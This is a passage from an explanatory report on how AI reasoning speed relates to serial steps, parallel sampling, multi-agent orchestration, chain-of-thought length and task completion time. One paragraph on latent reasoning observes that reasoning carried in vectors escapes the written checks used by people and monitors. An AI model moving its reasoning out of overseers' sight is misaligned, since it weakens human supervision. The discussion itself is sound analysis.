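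An ordinary processor is far better suited to this work. It performs roughly three billion simple operations per second in sequence and can overwrite results it no longer needs. If each step takes a few operations, a million steps take a few milliseconds. A model that writes a 200-token program at 100 tokens per second and then runs it has the answer in about two seconds, 5,000 times sooner than if it had written one token per step. The difference is so large because a language model uses far more computation than a simple step requires. A dense model with 70 billion weights would perform about 140 billion operations to evaluate a single logic gate in the way that Li and colleagues describe.

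The program still takes a million steps in order, so this is consistent with the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. But for steps that a program can carry out, the fast sequential processor that Liu and colleagues call for already exists, and an agent can use it as a tool. Ordinary programs routinely handle two of their four examples, cellular automata and many-body mechanics. A program can also solve the decision problem in their theorem by evaluating the circuit and picking the deepest gate that outputs 1.

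Moving reasoning into code works when someone can state the rule for each step in advance and a program can read the data. This covers calculation, simulation, sorting, and searches in which a program can check each candidate. It doesn't cover steps that require the model's knowledge or judgement, such as deciding which idea to try after a proof attempt fails, what an unexpected error message implies, or which document to read next based on the last one. A program can call the model for these steps, but then it has to wait for the model to generate tokens. Mathematical questions usually involve both kinds of step, because the model has to find an approach before a program can do the calculations.

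Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tests artificial tasks in which each instruction determines whether later ones run. Transformers became much less accurate as these tasks got deeper, while a small network of an older type that reads its input strictly in order handled much deeper ones. An agent could run such instructions as a program, but Keiblinger's practical example is harder to do this way. A programming agent often sees only part of a file or a list of recent changes, and its commands can have side effects that never appear on the screen, so it has to keep revising its understanding of the system as it works. It can list the files again with another command, but it still has to work out what the changes mean for its plan.

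Even if few steps need judgement, those steps can determine how long the whole task takes. Suppose one in a thousand of the million steps needs a judgement of 100 tokens, and each judgement depends on the one before. The program runs the other 999,000 steps in milliseconds. The 1,000 judgements total 100,000 tokens, which take 17 minutes to generate at 100 tokens per second and a little over two minutes at 750.

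## Can many short attempts replace one long chain of thought?

Extra chips of the same speed don't shorten the 17-minute chain of 1,000 dependent judgements. They would save time if a model could reach the same result by writing many short pieces of reasoning at the same time. Speed would then depend on money, because anyone in a hurry could rent more hardware.

A model can use the extra chips to make many complete attempts at the same problem, or to work on different parts of it at once. Repeated attempts mainly make answers more accurate. Dividing the work can save a lot of time, but only on some tasks.

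### Voting and verification

Parallel sampling means running several attempts at once and choosing or combining their answers. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. In majority voting, the system returns the most common answer. In best-of-n selection, a verifier, such as a second model or a program that checks solutions, picks the best of n attempts.

When attempts run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest but pays for all of them. At 50 tokens per second, 16 attempts of 2,000 tokens each take 40 seconds and use 32,000 tokens. A single chain of 32,000 tokens costs the same but takes almost 11 minutes. The 16 attempts cost the provider less, because it can run them as a batch and read the weights 2,000 times instead of 32,000.

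Waiting for the slowest attempt can cancel much of the time saved. Suppose one attempt in 20 runs to 10,000 tokens instead of 2,000. With 16 attempts, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one runs that long, and the wait then grows from 40 seconds to 200. A system can avoid some of this delay by ending the vote as soon as one answer has a majority.

Voting makes the most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. If a question has two possible answers, a vote among 11 attempts is right 75 per cent of the time when each attempt is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 25 per cent of the time when each is right 40 per cent of the time. With a perfect verifier, one correct attempt is enough, so n attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that each attempt is correct. Eleven attempts are almost certain to be enough if p is 40 per cent,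 but if p is one in 1,000, even 100 attempts succeed less than 10 per cent of the time.

### Finding a way through a graph

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studied a task on which short attempts rarely succeed. The model receives a shuffled list of the links in two separate but identical networks, a starting point and two possible destinations. It must find which destination is connected to the start, so a guess is right half the time.

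In the harder networks, a short path and a long path lead from each junction to the next, and a third path is a dead end. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained some small transformers on examples of the shortest route through these networks, and others on records of a search that follows one path and, if it fails, goes back to try another. On the largest networks, the models trained on searches always found a valid route, while those trained on shortest routes never did.

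The models trained on shortest routes couldn't tell which path was the short one, so they effectively guessed at every junction. The chance of guessing right throughout is 1 / (3 × 4^(d−1)), where d is the depth of the network. At a depth of five, this is one in 768, so a model needs about 530 attempts for an even chance that at least one succeeds. Each further level multiplies that number by four. A single longer chain can recover from a wrong turn, so it avoids this exponential growth.

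Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three open reasoning models with 32 billion weights. The models needed chains of about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, and parallel attempts helped only beyond that length. Lengthening the chains further eventually brought diminishing returns, and Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that extra attempts are then the better use of money.

A parallel algorithm can solve this task in few rounds, so the task is not inherently serial in the sense of the previous section. Each round combines the paths already found from every point, which doubles the distance covered. Independent attempts can't do this because they never exchange results. The exponential gap is therefore a weakness of parallel sampling and may not apply to other forms of parallel work.

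### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs no search. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. It then receives a few words at a time and has to report the running total of their numbers.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether voting could replace reasoning on this task. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, two words per turn and had it answer without a chain of thought. At each turn, they sampled enough answers to use as many tokens as an average chain of thought, then took a majority vote. Voting improved the results slightly, but they were still far worse than with a chain of thought. A larger model that also answered without a chain of thought was more reliable than the vote.

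Reliability at each step matters because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, its chance of completing t steps without error is p^t. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, about 690. A vote that corrected most mistakes would let a model complete much longer tasks, but in this experiment voting corrected few.

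Copies of the model could also divide this task and work in parallel. Ten copies could each add up a tenth of the words, and an eleventh could add the subtotals. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that addition can be parallelised in theory, but in their experiment every sample tried to update the whole total.

### Two studies of mathematics

Competition mathematics gives a more realistic test. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared three, six or nine independent attempts with the same number made in sequence. In the sequential version, the model could see its earlier reasoning and was told to look for errors in it. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, so both versions had the same token budget. They tested five open models on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

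Sequential attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one narrow loss. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B solved 76.7 per cent of the problems with six sequential attempts and 30.0 per cent with six parallel ones. Other gaps were much smaller. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points.

The 4,096-token limit on each attempt may explain part of the result. A model that needed more tokens could continue in the sequential version, but in the parallel version it had to start again each time. This would fit Qwen3-235B's scores on AIME 2024, which didn't improve when the number of parallel attempts rose from three to nine.

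With the same token budget, parallel attempts also finish much sooner than sequential ones. At 50 tokens per second, six full attempts take 82 seconds in parallel and 492 in sequence, and Sharma and Chopra acknowledge this drawback of sequential attempts. Their results can be used to compare nine parallel attempts with three sequential ones. The nine use three times as many tokens and finish in a third of the time, but the three sequential attempts scored higher in ten of the 15 combinations of model and test, and lower in four.

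Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They lengthened a model's chain of thought by replacing the marker that ends it with the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop. They compared this with using the same number of tokens for separate chains and taking a majority vote. With 16,000 tokens, voting was about 22 per cent more accurate.

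Ghosal and colleagues, for example, tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. By default, the model wrote an average of 385 tokens and got 82.2 per cent of the answers right. As they extended its chains to almost 16,000 tokens, accuracy first rose slightly, then fell to 70.3 per cent. Using the 16,000 tokens for parallel chains instead raised accuracy by about ten points. The parallel chains were also much faster, because at 50 tokens per second, 385 tokens take about 8 seconds and 16,000 take more than five minutes.

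### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Models | How the long chain worked | Better results from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Connections in a graph | Small transformers, 32B models | Search with backtracking | Long chain |
| Sinha and colleagues | Running totals | Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary chain of thought | Long chain |
| Sharma and Chopra | AIME, science questions | 20B to about 1,000B | Repeated review of earlier attempts | Long chain, 43 of 45 times |
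| Ghosal and colleagues | School and competition mathematics | 1.5B to 8B | "Wait" inserted when the model tried to stop | Parallel attempts |

The studies differ mainly in whether each short attempt was long enough to solve the problem. In the graph and addition tasks, the short attempts left out necessary steps. Ghosal and colleagues' parallel attempts were complete chains, which ended when the models stopped on their own. Most of the extra tokens in their single long chain came after the model had reached an answer, and continuing past that point can make results worse.

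How each study chose its final answer also mattered. In their sequential version, Sharma and Chopra took a vote among all the successive attempts, so a correct early answer could survive a later mistake. Ghosal and colleagues used only the last answer of the prolonged chain. In the graph experiments, picking an attempt with a valid route worked better than a majority vote, because only one attempt had to succeed.

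Model size may have contributed too, since larger models may be better at finding their own mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion weights. Sharma and Chopra tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, and the average lead of sequential attempts grew with size in both families. It rose from 5.5 points with GPT-OSS-20B to 7.2 with GPT-OSS-120B, and from 21.3 points with Qwen3-30B to 27.1 with Qwen3-235B. Model family therefore mattered more than size. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models kept the running total correct for longer, but they report the comparison between voting and a chain of thought only for Gemma 3 12B.

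Parallel sampling therefore mostly improves accuracy. If a problem needs a chain of 20,000 tokens, that chain takes 400 seconds at 50 tokens per second, whether the system runs one copy or 100. Parallel sampling saves time only if shorter attempts sometimes succeed by luck and a verifier can recognise them. Suppose one attempt in 50 finds the answer within 2,000 tokens. Running 100 such attempts in parallel then has an 87 per cent chance of finding it within 40 seconds. This is ten times as fast as the long chain but uses ten times as many tokens.

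### Models that branch their own reasoning

Researchers have also trained models to divide a problem instead of repeating it. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes this approach, known as adaptive parallel reasoning, in three steps:

1. While writing its chain of thought, the model issues a command to start several branches.
2. The branches continue at the same time, without reading one another.
3. When they finish, the system combines their results, for example by putting them one after another, and the main chain continues from there.

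The model decides when to branch. It can usefully do so when a proof splits into cases or when there are several solution methods to choose from. According to the survey of earlier work in *Second Thought* (2026), some researchers also let branches read one another's stored results before the branches merge, which could avoid repeated work.

*Parason* (2026) measures the time such a model needs by counting the tokens in the main chain and, for each set of parallel branches, only the tokens in the longest branch. Suppose a proof has an introduction and a conclusion of 1,000 tokens each, with three cases of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens in between. Writing it in order takes 11,000 tokens of time. Writing the cases in parallel reduces that to 6,000, a saving of 45 per cent. If the cases took 1,000, 1,000 and 7,000 tokens, the saving would be only 18 per cent, and adding more chips couldn't increase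 it.

### Agents that direct other agents

An agent can give parts of a larger job to other agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a system called Agent Swarm. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, creates sub-agents, assigns them tasks and uses their results. The system can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, according to Kimi's announcement.

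Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The sub-agents stayed fixed, because when a job fails it is hard to tell whether the orchestrator or a sub-agent was at fault. The reward had three parts:

reward = quality of the result + λ₁ × creation of sub-agents + λ₂ × share of subtasks completed

The second term countered the orchestrator's tendency to do everything itself. With that term alone, the orchestrator could earn reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the third term rewarded finished subtasks. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the result.

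Moonshot measured time in critical steps. For each stage of a job, it added the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent, then summed over all stages. If 20 sub-agents take ten steps each and the orchestrator takes one, the stage has 201 steps in total but 11 critical steps. If one sub-agent takes 40 steps instead, the stage has 41 critical steps, however quickly the other 19 finish.

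Agent Swarm was at most 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, even on searches that gather many items from separate sources, which are well suited to parallel work. It also found more of the right items with fewer errors, raising the F1 score, which combines the two, from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

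Using more agents at once doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures how much of the work different orchestrators run in parallel and how much time this saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the largest share in parallel, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly less. *SwarmBench* attributes this to how well the orchestrator structures the work, including whether it avoids repeated tasks and unnecessary waiting.

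### The port of Bun to Rust

A software translation can be split among many more workers than a proof with three cases. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it, so this is a company's account of its own product.

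According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner ran four groups of 16 Claude agents, and each group had its own working copy of the code. The 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, with two reviews of each change to look for faults. At the same average rate, a single agent would have needed about 128 days.

The agents could translate different files at the same time because the old code already specified what each part had to do. But the translated parts didn't fit together at first. Nothing compiled, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors, one section of the program at a time.

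The port took 11 days. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying he spent most of that time monitoring the agents' work, reading their output and having Claude correct the process when he found problems. He could check the result with an existing test suite of a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Since the first translation took two of the 11 days, even an unlimited number of translating agents could have saved only about two days.

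Anthropic reports that its developers used similar methods to migrate ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, in a month. Migrations of this kind used to take years, so dividing the work can greatly shorten a long job without making any single agent faster.

### Which tasks can be divided?

A task divides well if someone can define its parts in advance and no part needs another's result. Searching hundreds of documents, translating existing code and testing several unrelated ideas are examples. It also helps if the results are easy to check, as Bun's were, because otherwise reviewing them takes up the time saved.

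Tasks are hard to divide when each result determines what to do next. A programmer debugging a fault can test several possible causes at once, but the results determine what to test next. Designing a new program is harder to divide than translating an old one, because the agents first have to agree on how the parts will fit together. Many projects contain both kinds of work, and the steps that must happen in order limit the total time saved.

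In principle, a system could speed up dependent steps by preparing for every possible outcome. If each of ten judgements has two possible results, the system can make the first judgement and, at the same time, make each later one for every possible combination of earlier results. This takes a tenth of the time but requires 1,023 judgements instead of ten. Twenty steps would require more than a million. Open-ended judgements, such as how to continue a proof, have too many possible results for this to work.

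For the 1,000 dependent judgements, extra chips are more useful for avoiding mistakes than for saving time. If each judgement is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole chain is correct only 37 per cent of the time. If voting raised the accuracy of each judgement to 99.99 per cent, the whole chain would be correct 90 per cent of the time, but it would still take 17 minutes.

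## How many of a model's reasoning steps are needed?

On the same hardware, the 17-minute chain would take less than seven minutes if the model made each of the 1,000 judgements in 40 tokens instead of 100, although it would still have to make them one after another. A long wait can thus mean that the problem needs many dependent steps, or that the model uses many tokens on each.

Models with similar scores can generate very different numbers of tokens. On a mock version of AIME, Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on scored 58 per cent using an average of 27,000 tokens per question, while Grok-3 scored 56 per cent using 5,500. Grok-3 may do more computation per token, but a score at that level evidently doesn't require 27,000 sequential tokens.

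### How much longer have answers become?

Epoch AI reports that responses to benchmark questions are getting longer. The table gives its figures for five OpenAI models on GPQA-Diamond and on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two models write a chain of thought before they answer.

| Model | Released | GPQA: tokens per question | GPQA: score | MATH: tokens per question | MATH: score |
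|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 216 | 31% | 349 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 588 | 49% | 671 | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 797 | 67% | 1,300 | 83% |
| o1, high effort | December 2024 | 6,358 | 77% | 4,133 | 95% |
| o3, high effort | April 2025 | 7,607 | 82% | 3,219 | 98% |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, answers roughly doubled in length each year. Length then increased much more with the reasoning models, and o3 wrote 35 times as many tokens as GPT-4 on the science questions. On MATH, however, o3 wrote fewer tokens than o1 and scored higher.

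These figures end in April 2025. For later models, gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an Epoch AI comparison on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort got the same score with 5 million.

Models also write more because people give them bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of the growth in computation per task comes from larger tasks, and that more capable models need less computation for the same task. *Free()* (2026), a paper on discarding useless reasoning, says that recent models write from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning for a single problem.

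### Do people wait longer?

At 65 tokens per second, GPT-4's average answer to a science question would take 3.3 seconds and o3's would take 117 seconds. o3 would have to run at about 2,300 tokens per second to answer in 3.3 seconds, which is three times the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service. Serial speed on standard services has hardly changed since 2025, so anyone who always picked the strongest model probably waited much longer for an answer in 2025 than in 2023.

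The wait for a given level of performance has probably fallen. GPT-5.2 used about a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini to get the same score, so o4-mini would have to generate tokens almost nine times as fast to finish in the same time. This comparison covers only two models on one test and doesn't include their speeds. The trend for the strongest models since April 2025 is also uncertain because there is no comparable series after that date.

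### How much of the reasoning is superfluous?

In *The Virtues of Brevity*, Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) tested a simple way of choosing among parallel attempts. They had three models write five solutions to each problem and took the shortest. The table gives the accuracy on 400 AIME questions.

| Model | Single attempt | Shortest of five | Longest of five | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
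| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 89.0% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Grok-3-mini | 81.0% | 85.2% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.5% | 92.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% |

Choosing the shortest solution worked almost as well as taking a vote, and it saves time because the system can stop the other attempts as soon as one finishes. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the gains were smaller, and Grok-3-mini gained nothing.

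A chain may run long because the model is struggling with the problem, so the experiment doesn't show that forcing a model to be brief would make it more accurate. In 58 to 68 per cent of cases, the longer of two correct solutions to a problem contained a higher proportion of words such as "maybe" and "wait", which suggests that length is partly a sign of doubt.

A more direct test is to cut a chain short and ask for an answer. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six open models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They generated 16 chains per question and cut each one about every 256 tokens. They estimated the model's accuracy at each cut by having it answer 16 times. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first reached its highest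 value. By the end of the chain, accuracy was 9 percentage points below that peak.

Both figures are probably too high. An average chain has about 32 cuts, and the highest of 32 noisy estimates tends to overstate the true peak. If a model never finds the right answer, its accuracy stays at zero, so it is at its maximum from the start and the entire chain counts as superfluous. The model could also write up to 4,096 tokens for each test answer, so it may have finished some of the reasoning there.

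In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of hopeless chains by counting only those that ended in a correct answer. They looked for the earliest step after which the model could answer correctly. For two of their four models, the first step was enough in more than half of the chains. GPT-4o mini needed to read much more of the same chains to answer correctly. When it answered in place of Qwen3-30B on MATH problems, the superfluous share of the chain fell from 91 to 31 per cent. The early steps often didn't contain the solution, so Qwen3 must have supplied the rest itself.

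*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts only what a model writes after it has settled on its final answer.

| Study | What counts as superfluous | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | Tokens after the model settles on its answer | 41–52% |
| Guan and colleagues | Tokens after accuracy first peaks | 64% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Steps after the model could answer correctly | 61–93% |
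| Zhai and colleagues, GPT-4o mini answering | Steps after GPT-4o mini could answer correctly | 31–60% |

Removing 41 to 52 per cent of the tokens would make reasoning 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast, and removing 64 per cent would make it 2.8 times as fast. A model can't achieve the full speedup, because some of the text after its first answer checks for mistakes, and this text can be identified as superfluous only after the check has found none.

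### Why do models think for too long?

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the reward ignores length, no finite average length is optimal, because more thinking might help and isn't penalized. This result can hold only if more thinking never lowers accuracy, but Guan and colleagues measured such a drop. Still, such a reward plausibly encourages longer reasoning, since it doesn't penalize an extra check.

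Dinardi and colleagues point to another cause, which is that common training methods divide the reward by the length of the solution. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer comes to 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 over 10,000. A model that is likely to be wrong can therefore reduce the penalty per token by writing more.

Ghosal and colleagues offer a simple model of why extra thinking first helps and then hurts. They assume that it spreads a model's answers over a wider range. If the answers follow a bell curve centred at a distance D from the best answer, the expected reward is proportional to

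e^(−D²/2s) / √s

where s is the variance of the answers plus that of the reward curve. The reward rises until s equals D², then falls. Some extra spread makes it more likely that an answer lands near the best one, but too much scatters the answers everywhere. In their smallest model, accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 87.3 per cent with about 1,100 tokens, and the answers became more varied as the chain grew. They lengthened these chains artificially, however, so a model that stops by itself may behave differently.

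### Ways to shorten a chain

**Penalties on length.** Zhai and colleagues recommend subtracting λT from the reward, where T is the length of the chain and λ is the penalty per token. A λ that removes waste on easy problems can discourage necessary work on hard ones. On the mock AIME, for example, reasoning added about 25,600 tokens and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 22 to 58 per cent, a gain of 0.36 in expected reward. With λ at 0.00001, the penalty for those tokens would be 0.26, less than the gain. With λ at 0.00002, it would be 0.51, and the model would earn more by answering immediately. Some methods therefore adjust the reward to the difficulty of the problem.

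**Effort settings.** Many services let users choose how much a model reasons. A newer model at a lower setting often outperforms an older one at a higher setting. The software developer Fabisevich (2026), in *The Cost Of Intelligence Isn’t Going Up, Your Expectations Are*, reports that GPT-5.5 at medium effort beat GPT-5.4 at its highest setting while using far fewer tokens. But one setting rarely suits every question. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models tend to reason too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones.

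Guan and colleagues calculated how few tokens an ideal controller, which knows which answers are correct, would need to match the accuracy of full reasoning. It would need 71.4 per cent of the tokens if it could only switch reasoning on or off for each question, 35.0 per cent if it could set a separate limit for each question, and 14.2 per cent if it could stop each chain at the best moment. The three real methods they tested did not do as well.

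*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) studies models whose weights are stored in fewer bits. This quantization makes each pass faster but can lengthen the reasoning. Making 50 hesitation words, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", less likely shortened the reasoning without lowering accuracy. Applying the same penalty to a set of tokens that quantization had barely affected reduced accuracy and lengthened the reasoning by up to 41 per cent. *CALM* (2026) also suppresses such words, rather than forcing the model to stop, because a model can't recover from stopping too early.

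Developers can train or instruct a model to reason in fewer words. Chain of Draft, for example, limits each step to a short note. Leaving out words loses little if they only made the text fluent, but if they recorded intermediate results, the model has to do more of the computation within each forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. LightThinker instead compresses thoughts into internal representations. If the model writes each thought in full before compressing it, compression reduces the memory that later passes have to read but doesn't save the time spent writing the thought.

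### Reasoning without words

A model can also reason without turning its thoughts into tokens. Each pass ends with a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which the model normally uses to pick the next token. In latent reasoning, the model instead feeds this vector directly into the next pass. Each thought still takes a full pass and depends on the one before, so latent reasoning doesn't by itself reduce the number of passes.

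Reasoning in vectors instead of tokens saves forward passes only if one vector can replace several tokens. A vector has the capacity for this, since a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits of information, while a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits. But a trained model may use only a small part of that capacity. Speculative decoding would also be harder to apply, because a draft model would have to predict thousands of numbers instead of one token from a fixed list.

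Another design repeats some of the layers before the model writes each token. If an 80-layer model runs 40 of its layers three times, each token passes through 160 layers and takes about twice as long. The model then saves time only if it writes less than half as many tokens.

Both designs make the reasoning harder to supervise, because people and monitoring programs can check a written chain of thought for mistakes or bad intentions but can't read a vector in the same way. Part of a model's reasoning is already invisible, and Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that the amount frontier models can do without written steps is growing exponentially.

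### Where shortening fails

A smaller share of the reasoning is superfluous on harder problems. In Zhai and colleagues' smallest model, the superfluous share fell from 73 per cent on the easiest MATH problems to 46 per cent on the hardest. In Guan and colleagues' tests, it averaged 79 per cent on MATH and 57 per cent on AIME. GPT-OSS-20B, the least wasteful model they tested, reached its peak accuracy on AIME only after about two thirds of the chain, so stopping exactly at that point would make its reasoning only about 1.5 times as fast.

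Removing the reasoning altogether lowers scores much more on hard problems. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 36 points on the mock AIME and 11 on GPQA.

None of these studies establishes how few reasoning steps models need for the hardest work they now do. Zhai and colleagues limited chains to 8,192 tokens and Guan and colleagues to 32,768, so neither study could test problems that need 100,000. If the trend with difficulty continues, a smaller share of the steps can be cut on such problems.

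### Spending speed on more steps

Developers often let models take more steps when steps become faster or cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that larger models and longer reasoning have offset, and in some cases outweighed, falling prices. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* stresses that the cost of reaching a given level of capability still falls rapidly. Both can be true because people move to a higher level of capability once the old one becomes cheap.

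Intercom, for example, sped up its customer-service agent to make time for added reasoning on difficult questions. Customers who asked those questions got more carefully considered answers, but not faster ones.

Where people will tolerate a fixed delay, developers can use faster inference to generate more reasoning instead of shortening the wait. In one minute, a model generates 3,240 tokens of reasoning at 54 tokens per second and 45,000 at 750. But developers have a reason to stop sooner, because additional reasoning brings diminishing returns. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, notes in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens.

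Demand for tokens is nevertheless growing quickly among the people with the best access to them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Some of that growth may come from running more agents at once, which doesn't make any single chain of reasoning longer.

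## Does faster generation make whole tasks faster than people do them?

Faster generation doesn't shorten the time that tools, experiments and human review take, so how much it speeds up a whole task depends on the share of time spent on generation.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a formula for how much a whole job speeds up when one part of it becomes faster. Suppose generation takes a fraction f of a task's time and becomes s times as fast. Generation then takes f/s of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − f, so:

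speed-up of the whole task = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The speed-up of the whole task can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. If generation takes 90 minutes of a 100-minute task, even instant generation leaves ten minutes of other work, so the task can become at most ten times as fast. If generation takes 50 of the 100 minutes, the task can become at most twice as fast.

The fraction f is a share of the time the work took before the speed-up. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and four hours in meetings. If the agent makes coding four times as fast, the coding would have taken 16 hours without it and the whole job 20, so f is 0.8 and the researcher is 2.5 times as productive overall. Someone who mistakenly set f at 0.5, because coding fills half of the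 new working day, would calculate a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

### Two tests by Cerebras

In July 2026, Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of professional tasks, with and without the Ultrafast service. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which is based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Er reports that both runs used the same agent program and reasoning effort. Ultrafast generates tokens up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, but it finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast.

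Solving Amdahl's law for f gives f = (1 − 1/5.6) / (1 − 1/s). If generation was 14 times as fast (s = 14), it took up 88 per cent of the original time (f = 0.88), and no chip could make these tasks more than 8.7 times as fast. But 14 is the maximum speedup, and the average may have been lower. Each row of the table is consistent with the measured result.

| Actual gain in generation speed | Generation's share of the original time | Total speed-up if generation speed doubles again | Limit for any chip |
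|---|---|---|---|
| 14× | 88% | 6.8× | 8.7× |
| 10× | 91% | 7.5× | 11× |
| 8× | 94% | 8.3× | 16× |
| 5.6× | 100% | 11.2× | none |

In the first row, a task that used to take 100 minutes now takes about 18, and more than 11 of those minutes are spent on work other than generation. A chip twice as fast would save only another three minutes in that row, but would halve the time in the last row. Determining which row is right would require the average number of tokens per second in both runs, which Cerebras has not published.

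Cerebras also ran a test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Ultrafast finished in 11 hours 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Fable 5 took 78 hours 27 minutes, about seven times as long. This is a poor test of generation speed because the two runs used different models in different agent programs. By Cerebras's figures, Ultrafast generates tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5. The speedup on the whole test may have been smaller because both systems also spent time on tools, or because Sol wrote about 1.6 times as many tokens per question. Comparing Sol with itself at two speeds would have been a better test.

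### Tools and experiments

Much of the remaining time goes to compiling code and running tests in programming, and to running experiments in research. OpenAI's hope of replacing overnight batches of experiments with several rounds in a working day therefore depends on how long the experiments take. Three rounds in a nine-hour day leave three hours for each, including the time researchers need to read the results. An experiment that trains a model for eight hours will still run overnight, however quickly an agent writes the code for it. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the overnight time is taken up by its researchers' agents and how much by the experiments.

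Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but faster generation can change it. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Er used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now gets the result before he can turn to something else. If he no longer loses his train of thought, he saves more time than the wait itself took. But faster generation can also create extra work, because someone may have to read everything the model writes.

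### Review by people

When OpenAI's own systems fail, engineers use Ultrafast to read logs and prepare a fix, but they still decide what to do and when to install the fix. On work like this, the time people need to check a result limits the gain from faster generation.

The GDPval tasks give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks a model for a result, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the model's work isn't good enough. With a single attempt, the expected time is:

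expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time the review takes, w is the chance that the expert accepts the result, and H is the time the expert needs without the model. H averages seven hours. R is perhaps one hour, since graders took more than an hour over each comparison of finished work. In 2025, the best model's work was at least as good as the expert's 47.6 per cent of the time.

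If the model takes ten minutes, the expected time for the whole task is 4.8 hours. If it is 14 times as fast, it takes 43 seconds, and the expected time falls by nine minutes to 4.7 hours. If the slower model's work were acceptable 80 per cent of the time, the expected time would be 2.6 hours. As long as a person checks everything and redoes the failures, a more reliable model saves far more time than a faster one. A slower model that reasons for longer could therefore get the task finished sooner if its work is acceptable more often.

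In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technical director set a goal of using AI to double output, measured by pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally check before it becomes part of the main version. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer.

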